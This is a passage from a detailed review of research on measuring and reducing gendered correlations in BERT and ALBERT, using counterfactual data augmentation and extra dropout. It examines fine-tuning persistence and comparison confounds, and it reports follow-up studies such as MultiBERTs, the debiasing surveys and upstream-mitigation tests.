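The pattern across the three models is also odd, because opposite-gender replacement should weaken a gender association most. If a context has 90 male names and 10 female ones, adding opposite-gender copies gives 100 of each, while adding random copies gives about 140 and 60. But opposite-gender replacement did no better than same-gender replacement on the A–M names, and it raised the score for nouns. Same-gender replacement took the A–M score from 3.9 to 2.5, so about half of the improvement with random names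 must come from something other than mixing the genders.

Perhaps random replacement teaches the model that a first name predicts little about the rest of the sentence. That would lower DisCo scores for all names without removing a concept of gender. The group made a similar suggestion, that replacing names could weaken several kinds of correlation at once because names also signal other aspects of identity. The main CDA experiment is further evidence against a general concept of gender, because swapping nouns had so little effect on the results for names.

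### Do the correlations come back?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it could undo any reduction in the correlations achieved during pretraining. The group tested this on STS-B with the three BERT Large models: the public one, the one with more dropout and the one with CDA. They first trained only the output layer, then the whole model, and tracked accuracy and *r* throughout. Both generally rose together as the models learned the task, but *r* stayed lower in the models with more dropout or CDA. The group concluded that these two models resist relearning the correlations.

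They then repeated the fine-tuning with more and more of the model's 24 layers frozen, up to 23. A frozen layer keeps its pretrained parameters. The experiment is meaningless for ALBERT, because its layers share their parameters. The CDA model had the lowest correlations throughout and stayed as accurate as the public one. The dropout model had the second-lowest correlations, but its accuracy fell when most layers were frozen, which suggests that the extra dropout also removed some useful information. With 16 layers frozen, it was still accurate and its correlations were somewhat lower, so freezing some layers might be an easy way to reduce correlations further.

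For CDA this is good evidence, since the model learned to judge similarity about as well as the public one and its average *r* was near zero. For dropout, "resistance" is a strong word for an *r* that ended at 0.43 instead of 0.56. The low values at the start also mean little, because a model that can't yet judge similarity won't score sentences about nurses consistently either.

The wider claim that the improvements survive fine-tuning depends almost entirely on STS-B. The group kept the pretrained models frozen for Winogender, so that test couldn't show whether fine-tuned models relearn the correlations, and on Bias-in-Bios there was no improvement to preserve.

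### What the comparisons leave open

The group chose the dropout rates that gave the lowest correlations and then reported those same correlations, which makes dropout look better than it is. The exaggeration is probably small. If nine settings were equally good, and each score was an average of five runs with a spread of 0.08, the lowest score would be only about 0.05 below the typical one, whereas the Winogender *r* fell by 0.27. The 0.05 estimate ignores differences between pretraining runs, however, and the paper has no data on those.

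A more serious problem is that the dropout model was also trained for 100,000 extra steps, on Wikipedia alone, whereas the public BERT was trained on books as well. It should be compared with a model given the same extra training at the default dropout rates. A full grid search over the three values would have included one, but the paper doesn't report it. For ALBERT, the search didn't include the default rate of zero, so it produced no such model.

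The effect of CDA is similarly hard to isolate, because those models were trained from scratch and so differ from the public ones in their random seeds as well as in the swapped sentences. Their training text may also differ, since FairNLP's *ALBERT Large (CDA)*, a later description of one of them, lists only Wikipedia as its source. A new model trained the same way without the swaps would have separated the effect of the swaps from these other differences. The seed is unlikely to explain the large falls on STS-B, which appear in both BERT and ALBERT, but it could partly explain the fall from 0.37 to 0.25 on Winogender.

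The results also don't show which method is better, because the two kinds of model were trained so differently. But on the same amount of hardware, the extra dropout training for BERT took 3.5 hours, while CDA took 36.

### The Zari models

Google released four treated models under the name Zari, a BERT Large and an ALBERT Large for each method. They are named after an Afghan Muppet created to show that a little girl can do as much as anyone else. A group called FairNLP later put copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uploading *bert-cda* in January 2024.

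The release let other researchers test the models with measures that the Google group hadn't used. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, ran all four models on corrected versions of two sets of paired sentences, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50 is neutral. For BERT, dropout lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 57.6 to 52.7 and the StereoSet score from 65.0 to 57.3, while CDA left the CrowS-Pairs score unchanged and lowered the StereoSet score to 62.2. For ALBERT, CDA improved the StereoSet score but moved the CrowS-Pairs score from an almost neutral 50.3 to 56.0. The dropout models were trained starting from the public ones, as FairNLP's *BERT Large Uncased (dropout)* also states, though Zakizadeh and Pilehvar describe them as trained from scratch.

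A lower score can also mean that a model has become worse at recognising gender when the sentence makes it clear. *DiFair* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) tested this ability and found that the score of a BERT Large with extra dropout, apparently the Zari model, fell from 64.8 to 19.7 out of 100.

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, fine-tuned both CDA models on Bias-in-Bios and found no significant improvement in the gap between the true positive rates for men and women, which matches the lack of change in the original paper. But swapping or deleting gendered words in the biographies narrowed the gap, and swapping them in both the pretraining data and the biographies narrowed it most.

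Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, used the ALBERT model with CDA and also judged swaps in pretraining alone insufficient for this task. Swapping words in the biographies almost stopped their models from changing their answers when the gendered words changed, but it hardly narrowed the gap between real men and women. The two studies' results differ on how much swapped biographies help with that gap.

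## How the findings fared in later studies

The Google group had only one pretrained copy of each public model, so some of the differences between models could have come from the random seed. Two later studies that shared authors with the original paper measured how large such chance differences can be. Other researchers tried CDA and dropout on new benchmarks, or questioned whether corrections made before fine-tuning still help afterwards.

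### Identical training, different correlations

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, pretrained BERT Large five times with the same settings but different random seeds. They fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task, giving 100 models for STS-B and 100 for pronoun resolution, and measured gendered correlations with the adapted STS-B and Winogender. Beutel, Wang and Webster co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one.

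The 100 models were almost equally accurate, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90 on STS-B and between 0.960 and 0.965 on pronoun resolution. Their gendered correlations varied far more, with *r* ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 on STS-B and from 0.26 to 0.51 on Winogender. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure like this underspecified, because it can produce many models that perform about equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

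Among the four public Base and Large models in the 2020 paper, *r* varied by 0.08 on STS-B and 0.22 on Winogender. Both gaps are smaller than the spread among copies of a single model trained from different random seeds, so the seed alone might explain why ALBERT Large scored higher than ALBERT Base.

The set-ups differ, however. The range of 100 single runs is naturally wider than that of a few five-run averages. D'Amour and colleagues also used the version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters and fine-tuned it for pronoun resolution, whereas the 2020 group kept its models frozen.

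Averaging over fine-tuning runs does not remove differences that arise in pretraining, which were considerable. D'Amour and colleagues compared the variation between the five pretrained copies with the variation among fine-tuning runs of the same copy, using a ratio that would be about 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. The ratio was 9.7 for the STS-B correlations and 7.9 for the Winogender ones.

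The study also supports testing gendered correlations separately from accuracy better than the original paper did. An accurate model doesn't need strong gendered correlations, because the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its gendered correlation was only 0.21 on STS-B and 0.08 on pronoun resolution.

Gender was also one of the main areas where the copies differed. D'Amour and colleagues compared similarity ratings from 20 fine-tuned versions of one checkpoint and found that the largest single pattern in how the ratings differed accounted for 22% of the variation. The sentences at the extremes of this pattern paired "man" with "receptionist" or "woman" with "mechanic", which some versions treated as near contradictions and others did not.

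### MultiBERTs: 25 copies instead of one

To help other researchers address this concern, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released *The MultiBERTs*, 25 copies of BERT Base that differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. Each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, which helps explain why most studies use only one copy. Tenney and Pavlick co-wrote both this study and the 2020 paper, and Pavlick was the last author on this one. The study appeared at ICLR in 2022.

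Sellam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A researcher measures a gender correlation of 0.35 in one BERT checkpoint, then 0.25 after applying a treatment to it. The researcher then trains a new model with the treatment from the start and gets 0.30. With only one model of each kind, the researcher can't tell whether the treatment works or which version of it is better.

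Their answer is to average over many seeds and to estimate how uncertain that average is. For a treatment applied to each of the 25 existing copies, the average effect is

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25}\left(r'_j - r_j\right),$$

where $r_j$ is the score of copy $j$ before the treatment and $r'_j$ its score afterwards. Matching each copy with itself makes a consistent effect easier to see. Suppose that three copies start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and end at 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45. The two sets of scores overlap, but every copy has improved by 0.15.

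The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by resampling its results. They drew 25 copies at random from the original 25, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and did the same with Winogender's 60 occupations. They then recalculated the average effect, and repeated the process 1,000 times. The *p*-value is the share of draws in which the effect is in the opposite direction from the one expected. Resampling the occupations matters because a result might depend on a few unusual ones.

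Without treatment, *r* ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. The mean was 0.423, so the public BERT Base, which scored 0.43 in the 2020 paper, is typical. The researchers then trained each copy for another 50,000 steps on the 2020 group's gender-swapped data. This cut the mean to 0.261 (*p* = 0.001) and did not significantly change accuracy.

The researchers also trained 25 new models with CDA from the beginning. These had a mean *r* of 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models given added training. The comparison was unpaired because the new models had no counterparts among the old ones. The difference of 0.064 was not significant (*p* = 0.132), though it would have looked significant if they had resampled only the seeds (*p* = 0.005). Training from scratch may reduce the correlation more than added training does, but the study doesn't establish this.

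This is the strongest confirmation of any result in the 2020 paper. It shows that CDA's effect on Winogender comes from the training procedure, not from one particular checkpoint. The reduction is also similar in size, at 38% here with additional CDA training and 32% in the 2020 paper, where the group trained BERT Large with CDA from scratch. The untreated copies did not get 50,000 extra steps of ordinary training, but that is only 2.5% of the original two million steps and is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

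The case study measured correlations only with Winogender and did not test dropout. The 2020 dropout results still come from one BERT checkpoint and one ALBERT checkpoint, and other checkpoints might respond differently.

### CDA and dropout on other benchmarks

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared CDA and dropout with three other methods on the intrinsic benchmarks CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and SEAT. SEAT compares the vectors a model produces for simple sentences such as "this is a [word]".

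SEAT needs two sets of gendered sentences, $A$ (male) and $B$ (female), and two sets about contrasting concepts, such as career ($X$) and family ($Y$). For each concept sentence $w$, it calculates how much closer $w$ lies to the male sentences than to the female ones:

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b).$$

The effect size is the average $s$ for $X$ minus the average for $Y$, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over both sets. An effect size of zero means that both concepts are equally close to each gender in the model's vectors. The table gives the average absolute effect size over six gender tests and the accuracy on GLUE, a collection of general language tasks.

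| Benchmark | BERT Base | BERT, CDA | BERT, dropout | GPT-2 | GPT-2, CDA | GPT-2, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT (0 is neutral) | 0.620 | 0.722 | 0.765 | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| StereoSet, % (50 is neutral) | 60.28 | 59.61 | 60.66 | 62.65 | 64.02 | 63.35 |
| CrowS-Pairs, % (50 is neutral) | 57.25 | 56.11 | 55.34 | 56.87 | 56.87 | 57.63 |
| GLUE average | 77.74 | 77.52 | 76.28 | 73.01 | 74.21 | 73.16 |

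For BERT, both methods made the SEAT result worse and the CrowS-Pairs result slightly better. Two-thirds of CDA's increase on SEAT came from one of the six tests. On CrowS-Pairs, which has 262 pairs about gender, CDA changed the balance by three pairs and dropout by five. In GPT-2, an early model that generates text word by word, neither method improved any of the three gender scores.

Meade and colleagues doubted that SEAT detects bias reliably, because it found no significant gender bias in the untreated GPT-2. They also pointed out that a model choosing at random would get a perfect 50% on StereoSet, so a treatment can improve the score by making the model worse at language. None of the three benchmarks can show that a model is free of bias. Scores also vary by chance. On StereoSet's combined score, which also rewards sensible language, D'Amour and colleagues found that their five identical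 copies of BERT Large differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard.

In their survey, Meade and colleagues did not directly replicate the 2020 experiments. They treated BERT Base instead of BERT Large, applied CDA through extra training instead of from scratch, and used none of the four original measures. SEAT is especially different from Winogender because it measures distances between vectors, not how the model resolves pronouns. A model could keep a gender association in its vectors but rely on it less when the sentence shows whom the pronoun refers to. The results therefore don't overturn the improvement on Winogender, but they count against a broader claim that CDA and dropout weaken gendered correlations on every measure.

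The survey also tested the 2020 group's untested hope that dropout might weaken correlations nobody had specified. With more dropout, BERT's SEAT effect fell from 0.620 to 0.554 for race and from 0.492 to 0.377 for religion. Its CrowS-Pairs scores also fell, from 62.3% to 59.0% for race and from 62.9% to 55.2% for religion, while its StereoSet scores barely changed. These results are mildly encouraging, though the CrowS-Pairs religion score comes from only 105 pairs, and its fall amounts to eight of them.

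### Can developers correct a model once?

*Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* recommends correcting a model during pretraining so that "any number of downstream tasks" benefit. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption behind this advice, that biases in a pretrained model carry over into the fine-tuned one.

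They worked with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and measured its bias before fine-tuning with sentences such as "she is a nurse". For each occupation, the score was

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{she}}}{\pi_{\text{she}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{he}}}{\pi_{\text{he}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the pronoun with the occupation in view and $\pi$ its probability with the occupation hidden. Dividing by $\pi$ corrects for a general preference for one pronoun. They then altered the model before fine-tuning it on Bias-in-Bios. In some versions they removed the gender component from its word vectors, in others they added random noise, and in others they skipped pretraining altogether.

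These changes greatly affected the pretrained model but had very little effect on the fine-tuned one. After the gender component was removed, the model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Even the version with no pretraining had similar gender gaps across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary model.

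The biographies explained most of the pattern. In a regression, a 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% increase in women's true positive rate relative to men's. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%, in the wrong direction.

Steed and colleagues' results do not necessarily contradict the Google group's finding that its treated models kept lower correlations on STS-B after fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues did not test CDA or dropout, and they used the one task on which the Google group had also found no improvement. Their results support the suspicion that models learn gendered correlations from the biographies used in that task, regardless of pretraining.

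The difference between tasks probably explains much of the conflict. A model learns much less about who holds which job from STS-B's sentence pairs than from the biographies, so associations from pretraining can affect its answers more.

An experiment by Steed and colleagues on a second task, detecting toxic comments, fits this explanation. Their model wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned certain groups, especially those containing the word "gay". When they deleted every comment mentioning such groups from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model still made nearly the same pattern of errors, but the pattern disappeared in a model without pretraining. Associations from pretraining therefore affected the results even when the task data contained nothing about a group.

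Developers who want to correct a model only once also need to know whether the correction changes its internal vectors. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on altered task data and measured how easily a small classifier could extract gender from its vectors. They report this as a compression score, where 4 means that the vectors make it possible to record everyone's gender in a quarter of the usual space.

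They then retrained only the model's final classification layer on the original data, keeping the rest frozen. If the bias came back, the correction had been superficial. The table shows some of their results. Bias for occupations is measured as the correlation (*r*) between the gap in true positive rates and the share of women. For coreference, it is the difference in F1 points between sentences that follow gender stereotypes and those that go against them.

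| Task and fine-tuning data | Compression | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Occupations, equal numbers of men and women by dropping examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Occupations, names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Coreference, original | 1.98 | 6.63 | 6.07 |
| Coreference, gender-swapped copies added | 1.50 | 2.30 | 3.67 |

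Dropping biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women more than halved *r*, but the vectors hardly changed, and most of the bias returned with the new classification layer. In coreference, adding gender-swapped sentences reduced both the bias and the gender information in the vectors, and much of the improvement remained.

In coreference, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the F1 difference but only 5% of the variation in *r* for occupations. The common finding that intrinsic and extrinsic measures disagree may therefore depend partly on the task and the intrinsic measure.

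Orgad and colleagues made their corrections during fine-tuning, so they did not test the Google group's procedure either. Their coreference result still makes it more plausible that CDA can make lasting changes to what a model represents. But they retrained only the last layer, which is a milder test than fine-tuning the whole model on a new task.

The two studies also had different results from balancing the biographies. Steed and colleagues found that balancing left the pattern of gaps almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.94 between the gaps before and after. One possible reason is that they had already deleted the pronouns. The biographies that Orgad and colleagues balanced still had pronouns, so balancing would stop "she" from being a useful clue to someone's job.

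These results support a narrower version of the 2020 advice. Correcting a model in pretraining can help on tasks whose own data contain little information about gender, but the phrase "any number of downstream tasks" is too broad. A developer still has to check the fine-tuning data and test the finished model.

### Use of the paper's methods since 2020

Researchers soon began using CDA and dropout as baselines for newer methods. Meade and colleagues included both in their survey partly because they were popular and easy to implement, and published their code so that others could run the same comparison. The strongest method they found was Self-Debias, which prompts a model to produce biased text and then lowers the probability of the words that the prompt made more likely. But it changes only the generated text, so it can't replace CDA in a model that a developer wants to fine-tune.

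Other researchers have also applied CDA to names. In *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) built a coreference test from 1,002 passages, mostly from novels, each in four versions: the original, one that swaps names within each gender, and two that reverse the characters' genders. They counted how often a model's answer changed between right and wrong across versions of different gender, then subtracted how often it changed across versions of the same gender, because models are sensitive to the names themselves.

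Xie and colleagues applied counterfactual data augmentation to the coreference training data in two ways, replacing names with neutral codes such as "E1" or swapping male and female names along with the other gendered words. For BERT Large, the score fell from 2.30 percentage points to 1.75 with codes and 1.30 with swapped names. For the large version of SpanBERT, it fell from 1.50 to 1.45 with codes and 0.15 with swapped names. With swapped names, the difference was no longer significant in three of the four models. This fits the Google group's finding that swapping nouns had little effect on names, although Xie and colleagues made the swaps in fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

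The Zari models and one of the paper's measures were still in use in 2025. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package for measuring and reducing bias in language models, with Winogender among its 13 datasets. The package also has a measure like the pronoun score that Steed and colleagues used. With this measure, unlike with DisCo, the researcher chooses the words to test. The package's examples for these measures still ran on BERT Base.
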